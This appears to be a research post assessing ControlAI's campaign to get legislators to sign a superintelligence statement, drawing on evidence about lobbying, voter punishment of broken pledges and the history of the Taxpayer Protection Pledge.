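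The rate given for the Big Ask is probably too low. Early day motions lapse when a parliamentary session ends, and the government announced its climate bill 18 months after the campaign's launch, in the Queen's Speech that opened a new session. If all 412 MPs signed one motion in the first session, the rate was about 23 a month. On the other hand, MPs routinely sign such motions, about 200,000 people wrote letters in support of the campaign, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was a problem. Zero Hour asks for more than either of the other campaigns, because its supporters back a particular bill.

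The authors declared a conflict of interest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the authors' volunteer group, Torchbearer Community, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on the draft. The post also recommends giving ControlAI more money. None of this makes the figures wrong, but several of the authors' choices make the campaign look better.

lgonza counts ControlAI's signatures from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024. Including those three months would lower the rate from 7.8 to 6.6 signatures a month. lgonza also credits ControlAI with 31 signers a year for each parliamentary adviser, and ranks direct briefing above grassroots campaigns such as Zero Hour. But Zero Hour gained about 45 signers a year with one or two such staff, or between 22 and 45 for each, so the ranking depends on how many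 staff it had.

lgonza also lists six advantages that a campaign might have at its launch, including favourable public opinion and prominent early backers, and finds that ControlAI had none. That seems harsh on ControlAI's starting position. The People's Pledge gets credit for a poll in which 61% of the public wanted a referendum, while 79% of respondents in ControlAI's own YouGov poll wanted a UK AI regulator. And few campaigns can open a meeting with a warning signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of the companies they want to regulate.

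The comparison puts ControlAI at a disadvantage in other ways. ControlAI was compared with well-known and relatively successful campaigns rather than average ones, and its subject was much newer to politicians. Before its campaign began, the only sitting legislator found to have signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI was Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California. On balance, a small team recruited politicians unusually quickly on an unfamiliar issue, but the comparison does not establish that briefing them is more efficient than other methods.

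### Who signs

ControlAI calls its British coalition cross-party. Its public list, which is slightly short of the total, names 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures. The list doesn't give their parties, but the parties the MPs stood for in 2024 show that they are unevenly spread.

| Party | MPs elected in 2024 | MPs on the list | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 411 | 25 | 6% |
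| Conservative | 121 | 3 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrat | 72 | 1 | 1% |
| Scottish National Party | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| Reform UK | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Green | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The other two MPs belong to the Northern Irish parties Alliance and the SDLP. The claim is true in that eight parties have at least one MP on the list. But while entire parties with four MPs each have signed, hardly any MPs have from the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who together hold almost 200 seats. Conservatives are much more common among the peers who signed, with more than a dozen on the list.

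Small parties may be easier to recruit because one enthusiastic member can reach all the others, and because they have no ministers at Westminster whom a pledge could embarrass.

Almost all the Labour MPs on the list are backbenchers. Serving ministers have to defend government policy, so it is hard for them to sign an outside group's demand that the government keep a promise. The closest to an exception is Naomi Long, who returned as Northern Ireland's justice minister in 2024. Former ministers, who understand how government works but no longer have to defend a department's position, sign more readily. The list includes Anneliese Dodds, John Whittingdale, Viscount Camrose and Lord Browne. On Canada's list, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson are also former cabinet ministers. That list is more evenly divided between the country's two largest parties, with three Liberal MPs and four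 Conservatives.

Three of the four Labour MPs whom the party suspended in July 2025 for repeatedly defying it (Neil Duncan-Jordan, Brian Leishman and Rachael Maskell) are among the signers. If they vote for an AI bill against the government's wishes, their signatures will be a poor explanation for the vote, because they already often voted against the government.

The number of signers who plan to retire is unknown, since few MPs have declared their intentions this long before a general election. But more than a third of the signers are peers, who never face an election, so voters cannot punish them. Scotland and Wales elected new parliaments on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 32 devolved members may since have lost the seats that made their signatures useful.

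In the United States, the early signers of the AI Pact were far more partisan. More than 15 candidates had signed, all of them Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. The pact grew out of a campaign against money in politics, and a progressive political action committee funds it. Its co-founder Daniel Lobo-Lewis says Republicans would be welcome.

The organisers cannot yet call the pact cross-party, but the shortage of Republican names is only weak evidence that Republicans oppose its demands. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, has temporarily halted the construction of data centres, which goes further than the pact. Republicans may simply be reluctant to join a list of Democrats, particularly if an opponent is on it. Abbott's challenger, Gina Hinojosa, has signed. Each new Democratic name could make the pact a little harder for a Republican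 to sign.

An organiser can avoid seeming partisan by recruiting from both parties at the start. In a small pilot in 2024, the Center for AI Policy (2024), an advocacy group in Washington, sent candidates in notable races a questionnaire on AI safety. It endorsed two of them: Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, and Caroline Gleich, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Utah. Two endorsements are too few to show much about either party, but because the group endorsed one candidate from each, people were unlikely to mistake it for an arm of either.

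### Whether contact changes legislators

Field experiments can remove the selection effect. Researchers randomly choose which legislators a real campaign will contact, then compare the public records of legislators who were and were not contacted.

Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) reports an experiment in which supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill in New Hampshire emailed a randomly chosen set of state legislators. Those legislators were more likely to vote for the bill than those who received no emails. Butler and Miller's *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (2022) cites the experiment as evidence that lobbying can influence behaviour, but describes lobbying's effect on policy outcomes as contested.

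Constituents' emails are an inefficient way to recruit signers. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at least a thousand emails per signature. The briefings took about two meetings per signature. Bergan's result suggests that emails may be most useful after a politician has signed, when a vote is near. But the emails Bergan studied concerned a bill that legislators were about to vote on, and British MPs have not yet had such a vote on superintelligence.

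The evidence on professional lobbyists is less encouraging. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The lobbyists offered policy expertise to randomly chosen legislators, and the researchers found no change in two public measures of the legislators' positions. The same kind of information did have an effect when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff, so the legislators were apparently open to persuasion but wary of lobbyists.

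ControlAI's advisers are lobbyists in this sense, so the result is a reason to doubt that a briefing alone will change how anyone votes, though it does not rule it out. The state legislators in the experiments may already have had opinions on the bills, whereas many of the politicians ControlAI meets have never considered superintelligence and so have fewer existing views to revise. About half of those politicians take a public position afterwards, but a statement of support is easier to win than a vote.

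The staff result also points to an indirect benefit of the last step in ControlAI's process. When Lord Fairfax, one of the signers, secured his debate in January 2026, the House of Lords Library, which provides impartial research to peers, published a briefing on whether advanced AI can be kept safe and controllable. All peers could then read about the subject from parliament's own researchers, who, if Camp and colleagues are right, are more likely to persuade them than a campaign group is.

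Legislators also influence each other. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), Adam Zelizer used two field experiments in a state legislature to study cue-taking, in which a legislator adopts a trusted colleague's position instead of researching the question. Randomly selected legislators received policy information, and their colleagues' positions moved too.

This makes García Martínez's account of the list more believable. If positions spread between colleagues, early signers can bring in others whom ControlAI has never briefed, and some of the 47 or so signatures that its meetings do not explain may have come this way. It also suggests that who signs matters more than how many do, since a respected Conservative might bring in several colleagues and a twenty-sixth Labour backbencher none.

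A politician who signs because a colleague did, however, may know little about the subject. Such a signer has less conviction to add to C in the rule G < V + S + C, and is more likely to give way when the party objects. They may also withdraw their support if that colleague does. A list that grows this way could therefore contain many signers whose support depends on a few colleagues, and the total would overstate how many votes the campaign can count on.

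ControlAI could measure some of this itself. It has one member of staff in Germany and cannot contact every member of the Bundestag at once, so it could choose at random whom to approach first. Six months later, it could compare that group's speeches and questions with those of the members it had not yet contacted, and then approach the rest. The comparison would measure the effect of the whole process, from email to public listing, but would probably understate it if the first group talked to the second.

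## Whether voters punish a broken pledge

A signer who has lost interest in a cause may still keep a pledge for fear of the voters, the V in the rule G < V + S + C. A breach costs a politician a vote only if a constituent knows about the pledge, learns that the politician broke it, cares, and has another candidate they can accept. Few voters may meet all four conditions. Suppose 20% of voters in a constituency know that their MP signed a pledge on AI, and a quarter of those hear about the vote that broke it. Half of that group are supporters of the MP who mind, and a fifth of these have another candidate they could vote for. The MP loses

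0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.005,

or half a percentage point of the vote.

In most experiments on broken promises, the researchers tell every participant about the promise and the breach, so the experiments test only whether people care and how they respond.

### The "No New Taxes" experiments

The political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling studied the pledge against tax increases that the campaigner Grover Norquist asks American politicians to sign. WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012) and The American Prospect (2012) describe their paper, *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments*. Tomz and Van Houweling ran their survey experiments in 2011, when Republicans in Congress were refusing to let the government borrow more without drastic spending cuts, and a credit-rating agency was threatening to downgrade the government's debt. Respondents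 chose between "Senator A" and "Senator B" without learning either senator's party. In the scenario, one senator had signed the pledge and then broken it, but had a good excuse because the new taxes came with spending cuts and would go towards reducing the deficit.

Senators who advocated higher taxes lost significantly more support if they had signed the pledge. Even respondents who agreed with what the senator had done, because they wanted a mixture of tax rises and spending cuts, called the pledge-breaker dishonest, immoral and spineless. The most likely kind of general election is between a Republican who has signed and a Democrat who hasn't. Tomz and Van Houweling estimated that breaking the pledge would hurt the Republican in such an election unless 98% of voters wanted higher taxes.

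Some simple algebra shows how extreme this is. Let q be the share of voters who want higher taxes, g the support the senator gains among them by breaking the pledge, and l the support lost among everyone else. The senator breaks even when

q × g = (1 − q) × l.

If q is 0.98, then g is about one forty-ninth of l. A senator who lost 25 points among opponents of higher taxes would gain only about half a point among supporters. Politicians can normally expect some reward for adopting a voter's position, but here breaking the promise cancelled nearly all of it. This is what Tomz and Van Houweling mean when they write that even voters who disagree with a pledge will punish a politician for breaking it.

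The researchers decided which senator had signed, so the result can't be a selection effect. But because they measured only how voters react, the experiments don't show that pledges change what senators do, only that a pledge could bind a politician who expects this reaction.

The Senate's vote on the "Buffett Rule" in April 2012 shows why the distinction matters. The bill would have set a minimum tax of 30% on millionaires, and 73% of the public supported it, far short of 98%. Susan Collins of Maine, who had refused to sign Norquist's pledge, was the only Republican senator to vote for it. Her vote is weak evidence that the pledge held the others back, because according to WBUR only 41 of the 47 Republican senators had signed. The other five who hadn't signed were as free as Collins, and they did not support the bill either. They must have had other reasons, and many of the signers probably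 shared them.

The journalist Ezra Klein objected that Tomz and Van Houweling's respondents knew nothing about the senators except their record on the pledge. Real voters know a good deal about an incumbent. Klein thought Tom Coburn, a Republican senator with a strong personal connection to voters in his state, might survive breaking the pledge, while a weaker incumbent would be unwise to risk it.

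Tomz and Van Houweling's paper gives a partial answer. They conclude that signatories would "almost never find it electorally optimal" to break the pledge, even in a national crisis that gave a senator every reason to do so. This is good evidence against the view that voters will forgive a breach that circumstances justify. It doesn't deal with Klein's point, because respondents who knew about the crisis still knew nothing about the senator's other work. Every respondent also knew about the breach, so the results are best read as close to the largest penalty voters would impose for a broken pledge.

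Klein also wondered whether Republicans could protect one another by all breaking the pledge together. The American Prospect doubted it, because a senator who privately favoured a budget deal would still want others to pass it, fearing that a challenger in the next primary would attack them for supporting it. If every senator reasons this way, the deal fails. British MPs don't face primaries of this kind, so a group of signers who voted against an AI bill on their whips' instructions would be better protected than the Republicans were.

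### Broken promises and unwelcome decisions

When a politician promises something a voter wants and then does the opposite, the voter dislikes both the broken promise and the decision itself. Many experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

*Promises made, promises kept?* (Schneider and Thomson, 2026) describes a survey experiment on how voters judge a politician who breaks a promise. In the summer of 2024, 1,407 Americans read about Gary Clark, a fictional candidate for a state legislature who promised either to end tax breaks for large companies or to expand them. For each respondent, Clark belonged to their preferred party and shared their view on the tax breaks. Clark won the seat, and the researchers chose at random whether he then kept the promise or broke it. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated his likeability at an average of 6.75 when he kept the promise and 4.37 when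 he broke it. The average ratings for competence were 6.80 and 5.13.

This is a large penalty, especially from voters of Clark's own party. But every respondent who saw Clark break the promise also saw him vote against their wishes on tax, so some of the fall would presumably have occurred even without the promise.

A laboratory experiment more cleanly separated objections to the broken promise from objections to what the politician did. Participants playing politicians made non-binding promises about how they would split a sum of money between themselves and the group. The other participants punished broken promises even after the researchers controlled for how much the politician contributed, so people seem to object to the breach itself. Because the game has no parties, no news coverage and only one issue, it is good evidence about why people punish broken promises, but it can't be used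 to estimate with any confidence how many votes are at stake.

Markwat (2021), in *Pledge-based accountability*, concluded that most voters think it important that politicians keep their promises, but more important that decisions match the voters' own preferences. That seems to conflict with Tomz and Van Houweling's finding that respondents condemned a senator for breaking a pledge even when they wanted the resulting policy. The difference may come from the alternatives available to voters. In Tomz and Van Houweling's general election, a voter who wants higher taxes can punish the Republican who broke the pledge by voting for the Democrat, without giving up the preferred policy. If the only other candidate opposed higher taxes, the voter would have to choose between punishing the broken pledge and supporting higher taxes, and Markwat's work suggests that most would support higher taxes.

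Supporters of AI regulation could face the same choice. A voter whose Labour MP signed ControlAI's statement and then opposed any binding rules could switch to the Greens, whose MPs elected in 2024 all signed the statement. But the voter might be reluctant to switch in a seat where the Greens have no chance and the main challenger opposes AI regulation more strongly than the MP does.

Voters may also punish broken promises more than they reward kept ones. *Asymmetric Accountability* (Naurin, Soroka and Markwat, 2019) reports two online experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 participants, run at the start and in the middle of a government's term. The experiments used real election pledges, which makes them more realistic than one about an invented candidate. Broken pledges often affected people's opinion of the government more than fulfilled ones did. Keeping a pledge could even reduce the government's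 overall support, because its opponents disliked the result more than its supporters liked it.

Not every study finds that broken pledges affect voters more than kept ones. *Do Election Pledges Matter?*, a two-wave panel experiment with 841 people, found that broken pledges lowered trust in the government and fulfilled ones raised it, though only under certain conditions. If broken pledges do weigh more, the safest course for a cautious politician is to sign nothing that might be hard to keep. An organiser who warns that voters punish broken pledges may therefore put off the unconvinced politicians whose votes would be most useful to secure.

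### Partisanship, time and excuses

Breaking a pledge hurts a politician more with voters in their own party than with voters in the other. In two survey experiments, on immigration and human trafficking, Bonilla found that respondents distinguished between kept and broken promises when the politician was from their own party, but not when the politician was from the other party. Respondents from the other party may already have disliked the politician too much for a broken promise to matter. A broken pledge would therefore do more damage in an American primary, where most voters belong to the candidate's party, than in a general election.

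Even a voter who notices a broken pledge may not act on it. Bonilla's respondents considered promise-keeping when asked whether a politician should be held accountable, but not when asked whether they approved of the politician. Voting depends at least partly on approval, so a constituent could agree that an MP should be held accountable for breaking a pledge and still vote for them.

Partisan reactions were more likely on immigration than on human trafficking, the less polarised of Bonilla's two issues. AI is probably closer to human trafficking in how polarised it is for now, since people from both parties have endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration. But the signers of the AI Pact are almost all Democrats, which suggests that AI regulation might become a party issue. If it does, more voters will judge a broken pledge by the signer's party.

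Delay also helps the politician. *When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* reports two survey experiments in which changing position hurt politicians more on some issues than on others, and the damage faded with time. A British MP who broke an AI pledge in 2026 might not face the voters until 2029, while a member of the US House of Representatives would wait two years at most.

Politicians can also blame circumstances. Schneider and Thomson tested this by telling half their respondents that something had changed between Gary Clark's election and his vote. Respondents who opposed tax breaks read that large companies had begun moving abroad, and those who favoured them read that the world economy had worsened. Clark's likeability after breaking his promise was 4.81 among respondents given this information and 4.37 among the rest. Even with the excuse, he was liked far less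 than if he had kept his promise.

Before the experiment, Schneider and Thomson asked respondents whether politicians can be right to break a promise when circumstances change, and almost two-thirds did not agree. The Finnish and German voters whom Ylisalo and colleagues studied were more forgiving when a coalition partner had blocked the pledge, perhaps because the party could not then decide the matter alone. Clark, by contrast, could still have voted as he had promised. A signer who opposed an AI bill because China had refused to stop its own research would be in Clark's position and should expect only a little sympathy.

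An organiser may welcome this strictness, but Tomz and Van Houweling warn that pledges can produce unrepresentative policies by deterring politicians from responding when public opinion changes. WBUR's commentary cites Max Weber, the German sociologist, who thought politicians should judge their decisions by the results. On that view, a senator who broke the tax pledge to prevent a default would deserve praise. A legislator who had promised to vote for a particular ban on superintelligence might later learn that the bill would drive research to a country with weaker controls. Voters might punish that legislator for changing position even if the new position was safer.

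### Evidence from elections

Survey respondents give their opinion at no cost and with the relevant facts in front of them. Elections provide a harder test.

Schneider and Thomson compared how governing parties fared in 69 elections in 14 countries between 1977 and 2015. The parties lost an average of 4.6 percentage points of the vote. Those that had kept all their promises held roughly steady, those that had failed to keep about 40% lost around 5 points, and the statistical model predicts a loss of 15 points for a party that breaks every promise. The comparison controls for unemployment, inflation and the party's previous vote share. However, governments that break many promises may also be less competent in other ways, and the study can't rule out that voters are punishing the incompetence.

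The figures also allow a rough estimate for a single promise. Parties in Western democracies make about 105 pledges per national election on average. If breaking all of them costs 15 points and each counts equally, one broken pledge costs

15 ÷ 105 ≈ 0.14 points.

Breaking a promise about pensions or immigration may lose a government several points, while breaking many others may lose it almost none. Labour's manifesto commitment to binding AI regulation would have to become far more prominent to matter as much to voters as a promise about pensions. An individual MP who breaks a signed pledge is even less likely to affect the national result.

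An experiment during Denmark's 2019 election campaign tested whether making a pledge wins votes. The researchers collected 201 pledges from the two largest parties and selected eight that ordinary people found relevant and broadly agreed with. They told randomly chosen members of a panel of 6,233 voters which party had made one of the eight. After the election, 19.2% of those who were told reported voting for that party, compared with 17.1% of those who were not. Few voters would have known about the pledge without a survey, so the researchers adjusted the 2.1-point effect to account for this and put the lower limit at 1.1 points.

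These effects are substantial in a close election. But the eight pledges were among the most popular and relevant of the 201, and the experiment tested the effect of making a pledge, not breaking one. The effect also came almost entirely from people who already identified with the party and knew little about politics.

The Danish panel also tested whether voters knew which party had made each pledge. Before receiving any information, 53% could name the party behind the best-known pledge, which was on pensions. A dispute over pensions had triggered the election. Only 5% to 11% could name the party behind pledges on immigration and the environment. These pledges came from the two main contenders for government and covered the issues voters cared about most.

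The Philippine experiment in *Making policies matter* (Cruz, Keefer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing whether voters enforce promises. Before the 2013 and 2016 mayoral elections in seven municipalities, the researchers asked candidates how they would divide the local development budget among ten areas, such as health and education. In 2016, volunteers from a church-based voter education group went door to door in randomly selected villages. In 54 villages they handed out leaflets showing the candidates' current promises. In another 50 they also handed out the 2013 leaflets, so that voters could compare the mayor's old promises with what the municipality had built since. A further 54 villages received nothing. After the election, the researchers interviewed 3,476 voters.

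Learning the current promises made people more likely to choose the candidate whose spending plans resembled their own preferences. Learning the 2013 promises mainly helped mayors who had kept them. Where the mayor had broadly kept them, voters who received the 2013 leaflets were about 11.5 percentage points more likely to vote for the mayor than voters who received no leaflets. Where the mayor had not, they were 1.5 points less likely to, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Voters who received only the leaflets on current promises did not favour mayors who had kept their promises any more than voters who received no leaflets did.

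This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in *Asymmetric Accountability*. Voters in the Philippines may have had lower expectations, since campaigns there usually rely on family ties, favours and cash payments for votes. A mayor who kept a spending promise would then have pleasantly surprised them, and voters who were told of a kept promise did rate the mayor as more honest and more capable. *Making policies matter* (2024), the version published in *The Economic Journal*, likewise emphasises the reward. The estimate of the penalty is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

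The finding more transferable to AI campaigns is that voters took the mayors' old promises into account only after someone had come to their door and told them about the promises. The volunteers spent five to ten minutes with each household and left the leaflet behind. Few pledge campaigns would have the resources to do that across a country, but one could do it in a handful of marginal seats.

### Estimating the cost of breaking an AI pledge

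None of these experiments involved a pledge about AI, so any estimate of what breaking one would cost has to borrow from other issues. The simplest version multiplies the share of voters who know about both the pledge and the breach by the support the signer loses among them. If 5% know and the breach costs 10 points among those voters, the signer loses

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points.

| Voters who know of the pledge and its breach | Loss if the penalty among them is 2 points | 10 points | 20 points |
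|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 10 |

For a typical backbencher, 5% may be too high. About 5% of Danes could identify the party behind the least-known of the eight pledges, and a party's promise gets far more publicity than an MP's name on a campaign group's web page. Voters would also have to hear about the breach. The 10-point penalty is a guess. The fall in Gary Clark's ratings suggests that voters who hear of a breach react strongly, but 2.4 points on a likeability scale can't be converted into votes. With the Philippine estimate of 1.5 points instead, the loss would be less than a tenth of a point.

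In a hypothetical constituency where 45,000 people vote and the MP has a majority of 5,000, losing half a point means losing 225 votes. If all 225 go to the runner-up, the majority falls by 450 and the MP still keeps the seat. To lose it, the MP would have to lose about 2,500 voters to the runner-up, or 5.6% of the total. If support falls by 10 points among voters who know about the breach, about 56% of voters would need to know for the MP to lose the seat. But if the MP had won by only 400 votes, losing half a point to the runner-up would be enough.

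Multiplying two averages may also overstate the loss. People who follow politics closely are the most likely to hear about a broken AI pledge, but in Denmark they were the least likely to change their vote because of a pledge. If they also react less to breaches, the penalty among voters who find out for themselves will be smaller than in a survey that informs everyone. But some of those who find out will have emailed their MP about superintelligence, and they may care a great deal.

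The campaigners' polls show broad support for AI regulation, but they don't measure how many voters would care enough about a broken pledge to switch candidates. They suggest that most voters would dislike both the broken promise and the decision itself, as Gary Clark's supporters did. But a voter can want superintelligence banned and still choose a candidate based on taxes, hospitals or immigration. To estimate how many would switch, a pollster would have to ask voters which issues will decide their vote, or ask them to choose between two candidates who differ on many things, one of whom has broken an AI pledge.

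The share of voters who know about the broken pledge is the number a campaign can most easily change. Raising it from 5% to 25% would increase the loss from 0.5 to 2.5 points without changing anyone's opinion of AI. An organiser with money for advertising could do this, and so could an opponent looking for evidence that the incumbent is dishonest. The organiser's sanction S therefore works partly by increasing V.

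Politicians must decide how to vote before they know whether anyone will run that advertisement. Suppose a signer sees a one-in-ten chance of a campaign that informs half the electorate, and otherwise expects 1% of voters to find out. With a penalty of 10 points, the expected loss is

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.59 points.

A broken pledge would probably go unnoticed, so almost all of the electoral risk to an MP comes from the small chance that a campaign publicises it. An MP in a marginal seat might keep the pledge to avoid that risk, while one with a large majority could ignore the risk. In the laboratory experiment, participants playing politicians kept their promises more often when they could stand for re-election.

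## How the anti-tax pledge has been enforced

Politicians have more reason to keep a promise if they expect someone to publicise a breach. Grover Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, has given Republicans that expectation since 1986, when candidates began signing its Taxpayer Protection Pledge. The many tax votes since then show how an organiser can enforce a promise, but also how hard it is to tell whether politicians kept it because of the enforcement or because they believed in it.

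### The text and its interpreter

According to *Common Questions Asked About the Taxpayer Protection Pledge*, the first anti-tax pledge appeared in New Hampshire's 1972 race for governor, before the group existed. The national version began with Ronald Reagan's tax reform of 1986, which removed deductions and used the revenue to cut tax rates. Many taxpayers feared that politicians would remove the deductions and keep the revenue. With Reagan's endorsement, the group and its allies began asking all candidates to promise not to do this.

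The federal pledge, reproduced in *The "No New Taxes" Pledge* (Gale and Kelly, 2004), commits signers to oppose any increase in marginal income tax rates, and any net reduction in deductions and credits "unless matched dollar for dollar by further reducing tax rates". A member of Congress who has signed can therefore vote to abolish a tax break if the same bill fully offsets the added revenue by cutting tax rates. The federal pledge does not cover payroll taxes, or new taxes on energy, consumption or wealth. State legislators sign a shorter and much broader pledge to "oppose and vote against any and all efforts to increase taxes", quoted in *Anti-tax pledge directs budget debates nationwide* (Williams, 2011).

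Americans for Tax Reform collects the pledges, publishes lists of signers and non-signers, and rules on whether a bill would break the pledge. Signers make the promise to their constituents, however, and the group insists that voters enforce it.

| Date | House signers | Senate signers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2004 | 216 | 42 | 258 |
| 2011–12 | 238 | 41 | 279 |
| January 2013 | 219 | 39 | 258 |
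| 2015 | 218 | 49 | 267 |
| Current Congress | 194 | 44 | 238 |

The total peaked in 2011–12. The current figures come from Americans for Tax Reform's online list, which also names 17 governors. Four Democrats in Congress had signed the pledge in 2004. Now no Democrats in Congress have signed it, while 88% of Republicans there have, according to the group.

The pledge applies for as long as the signer holds that office, though some signers dispute this. Political Wire's *Lawmakers Publicly Disavow Tax Pledge* (2011) relayed a report that the 238 names included several members who said they had refused to sign in their latest campaigns. In Indiana, two Republican committee chairmen said their pledges no longer bound them because they had signed years before taking responsibility for the budget. Another Indiana Republican compared the pledge to a marriage and wanted a divorce, Washington Monthly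 reported. Norquist told The Washington Times (2004) that legislators could ask him to take their names off the list at any time.

In a letter that Americans for Tax Reform (2015) published, Norquist describes the group's rulings as calling "balls and strikes". Some of the rulings are hard to reconcile. In 2011 California's governor wanted the legislature to let voters decide whether to extend some temporary taxes, and Norquist ruled that putting the question on the ballot would break the pledge. Williams reports that two years earlier the group had let Arizona Republicans put a sales tax increase on the ballot as long as they also cut spending. Yet when the Arizona legislator Debbie Lesko later ran for Congress, Americans for Tax Reform announced that she had broken her pledge in 2010 by voting to refer a $3 billion tax increase to the voters. This was apparently the same tax, although the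 measure she voted for may have lacked the required cuts.

Norquist wrote the "balls and strikes" letter to Louisiana legislators who wanted a ruling on a proposed tax credit. Their governor, Bobby Jindal, would accept tax increases only if a tax cut offset them. To provide that cut, he proposed a credit, known as SAVE, for a student fee that did not exist. Zaretsky, in *It depends on what your definition of “pledge” is…*, quotes the legislators calling it a "phantom, paper tax credit". Norquist replied that his group neither supported nor opposed SAVE, but that the credit could offset other increases. The House agreed to it to avoid further cuts to higher education, according to a summary by the Louisiana House of Representatives. The credit let legislators formally meet the terms of the pledge without giving taxpayers any real relief.

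### Posters and primaries

In April 2004, 32 Republicans in Virginia's legislature voted for a $1.38 billion tax plan. Norquist put their photographs on a "Least Wanted" poster, and anti-tax groups vowed to defeat them, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Savior or GOP Traitor Virginia Lawmaker Dubbed Both* (2005). Business groups set up a political action committee to defend the legislators. Six of those in the lower house faced conservative challengers in the June 2005 primaries, and five of the six incumbents won, according to a Washington Post article reposted in Radamisto's *Virginia 1 Grover Norquist Nil* (2005).

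Only four of the 32 had signed the pledge, so Norquist was mostly punishing people for voting for a tax, whether or not they had promised to oppose one. In the rule G < V + S + C, a sanction S that falls equally on signers and non-signers can change votes, but it isn't a binding effect of the pledge.

The threat continued after the primaries. Robert Hurt, who had appeared on the poster, ran for Congress five years later and went to one of the group's weekly meetings to repair the damage, according to Roll Call's *Vote Haunts Virginia Candidate* (2009). He won the seat. The Daily Torch, a campaign group's blog, celebrated when two committee chairmen lost their primaries after a later tax increase in Virginia. One of them, Joe May, had not signed the pledge when he voted for the 2004 plan. PolitiFact's *Anti-tax group says the lone Ohio incumbent to break tax pledge* recounts how Norquist's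 group advertised the defeat of the one incumbent in Ohio who had broken the pledge.

Campaigners have good reason to publicise defeats like these and to keep quiet about pledge-breakers who survive, so these cases don't show how often breaking the pledge ends a career. Lesko broke it and still won her seat in Congress, though her main rival had broken it too. But a few well-publicised defeats may be enough to make a cautious legislator see a vote for higher taxes as dangerous, even if defeat is unlikely.

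### Three episodes in Washington

George H. W. Bush won the presidency in 1988 after promising "no new taxes". In 1990 he accepted a budget deal that was supposed to cut spending by $2 for every $1 of tax increases. He called the deal a mistake during his 1992 campaign. He lost, and many people still believe the broken promise was the reason.

Bush's approval ratings, which Gale and Kelly trace, make this hard to believe. They fell around the time of the deal, though part of the drop may have been a reaction to news of how large the deficit was. They rose to about 90% in March 1991, after the first war in Iraq, before falling to 35% by July 1992. If voters were that pleased with Bush a few months after the tax increase, the increase can hardly explain most of the later fall. Breaking the pledge may still have lost him some votes, since approval ratings don't measure why people voted as they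 did. The belief is useful to Norquist even if it is wrong, because signers act on the penalty they expect.

The pledge had the most signers in 2011, during the standoff over the debt ceiling, the legal limit on government borrowing. The American Prospect quotes Harry Reid, the Democratic Senate leader, saying Republicans were "terrified" of violating the pledge, and Alan Simpson, a former Republican senator, saying many felt "trapped" by it. The Budget Control Act, which ended the standoff, cut spending without raising taxes, so signers never had to choose between the pledge and a default.

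If the pledge mattered in 2011, it did so by keeping a tax increase from reaching a vote. The House had 238 listed signers and a majority is 218, so a tax increase could pass only if some signers broke the pledge. But if House Republicans sincerely opposed higher taxes, they would have behaved the same way without signing anything. Some may even have liked appearing bound by the pledge, because opponents have little reason to press a negotiator for a concession the negotiator cannot make.

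Congress faced a tax vote at the end of 2012 because the tax cuts passed under George W. Bush were about to expire, just as automatic spending cuts took effect. This combination was known as the fiscal cliff. Several Republicans said they would ignore the pledge. Mark McKinnon, a former Bush adviser, told Michigan Public (2012) that Norquist "still swings a hammer" but had fewer nails to hit.

John Boehner, the Republican Speaker of the House, proposed a "Plan B" that would keep the tax cuts for people earning less than $1 million and let them lapse for everyone else. Norquist's group ruled that a vote for it would not break the pledge. Salon (2012) called this a technicality, since the tax cuts would all expire anyway and a bill that extended most of them did not, strictly speaking, raise anyone's taxes. The Club for Growth, another anti-tax group, still objected to the plan, according to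 Slate's *Grover Blinks, the Club for Growth Rages* (2012).

After Plan B failed, Congress turned to a compromise from the Senate. The House passed it by 257 votes to 167, with 85 Republicans in favour (Calculated Risk, *"Fiscal Cliff": House Passes Bill*, 2013). The tax cuts had expired nearly 24 hours before the vote (MPR News, *'Fiscal cliff' averted; new debt, spending fights loom*, 2013). Boehner voted for the deal, but his two most senior colleagues voted against it. Norquist said in an interview afterwards, "No Republican voted for a tax increase." He explained that all the rates had gone up and Congress had then lowered them for some people (Talking Points Memo, *Grover Norquist*).

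The argument turns on what the deal is compared with. Suppose the old law raised 100 in tax, the law after the cuts expired would raise 120, and the deal raised 105. Then

105 − 100 = +5, compared with the day before the cuts expired

105 − 120 = −15, compared with the day after.

The signers had promised to oppose tax increases, but the pledge did not specify the baseline for measuring an increase. In 2004 Gale and Kelly had read it more strictly. They thought it appeared to require signers to oppose the expiry of a temporary tax cut unless a new cut of equal size replaced it. By that reading, signers who voted for the deal broke the pledge.

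Norquist had a good reason for leniency. If he had accused the Speaker and dozens of other signers of breaking the pledge, and most had then kept their seats, the threat would have been much weaker. Instead he preserved the pledge's record and accepted higher taxes on the wealthy. Any count of how many signers kept the pledge therefore depends partly on the rulings of an organiser who wants the number to be high.

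### Whether signers vote differently

Gale and Kelly found that 99% of the signers in Congress who voted on the 2003 tax cut supported it, compared with 11% of non-signers. Party could explain nearly all of this gap, since 253 of the 258 signers were Republicans and about 90% of the non-signers were Democrats. The comparison is also a poor test of the pledge, because signers promise to oppose tax increases, not to support tax cuts.

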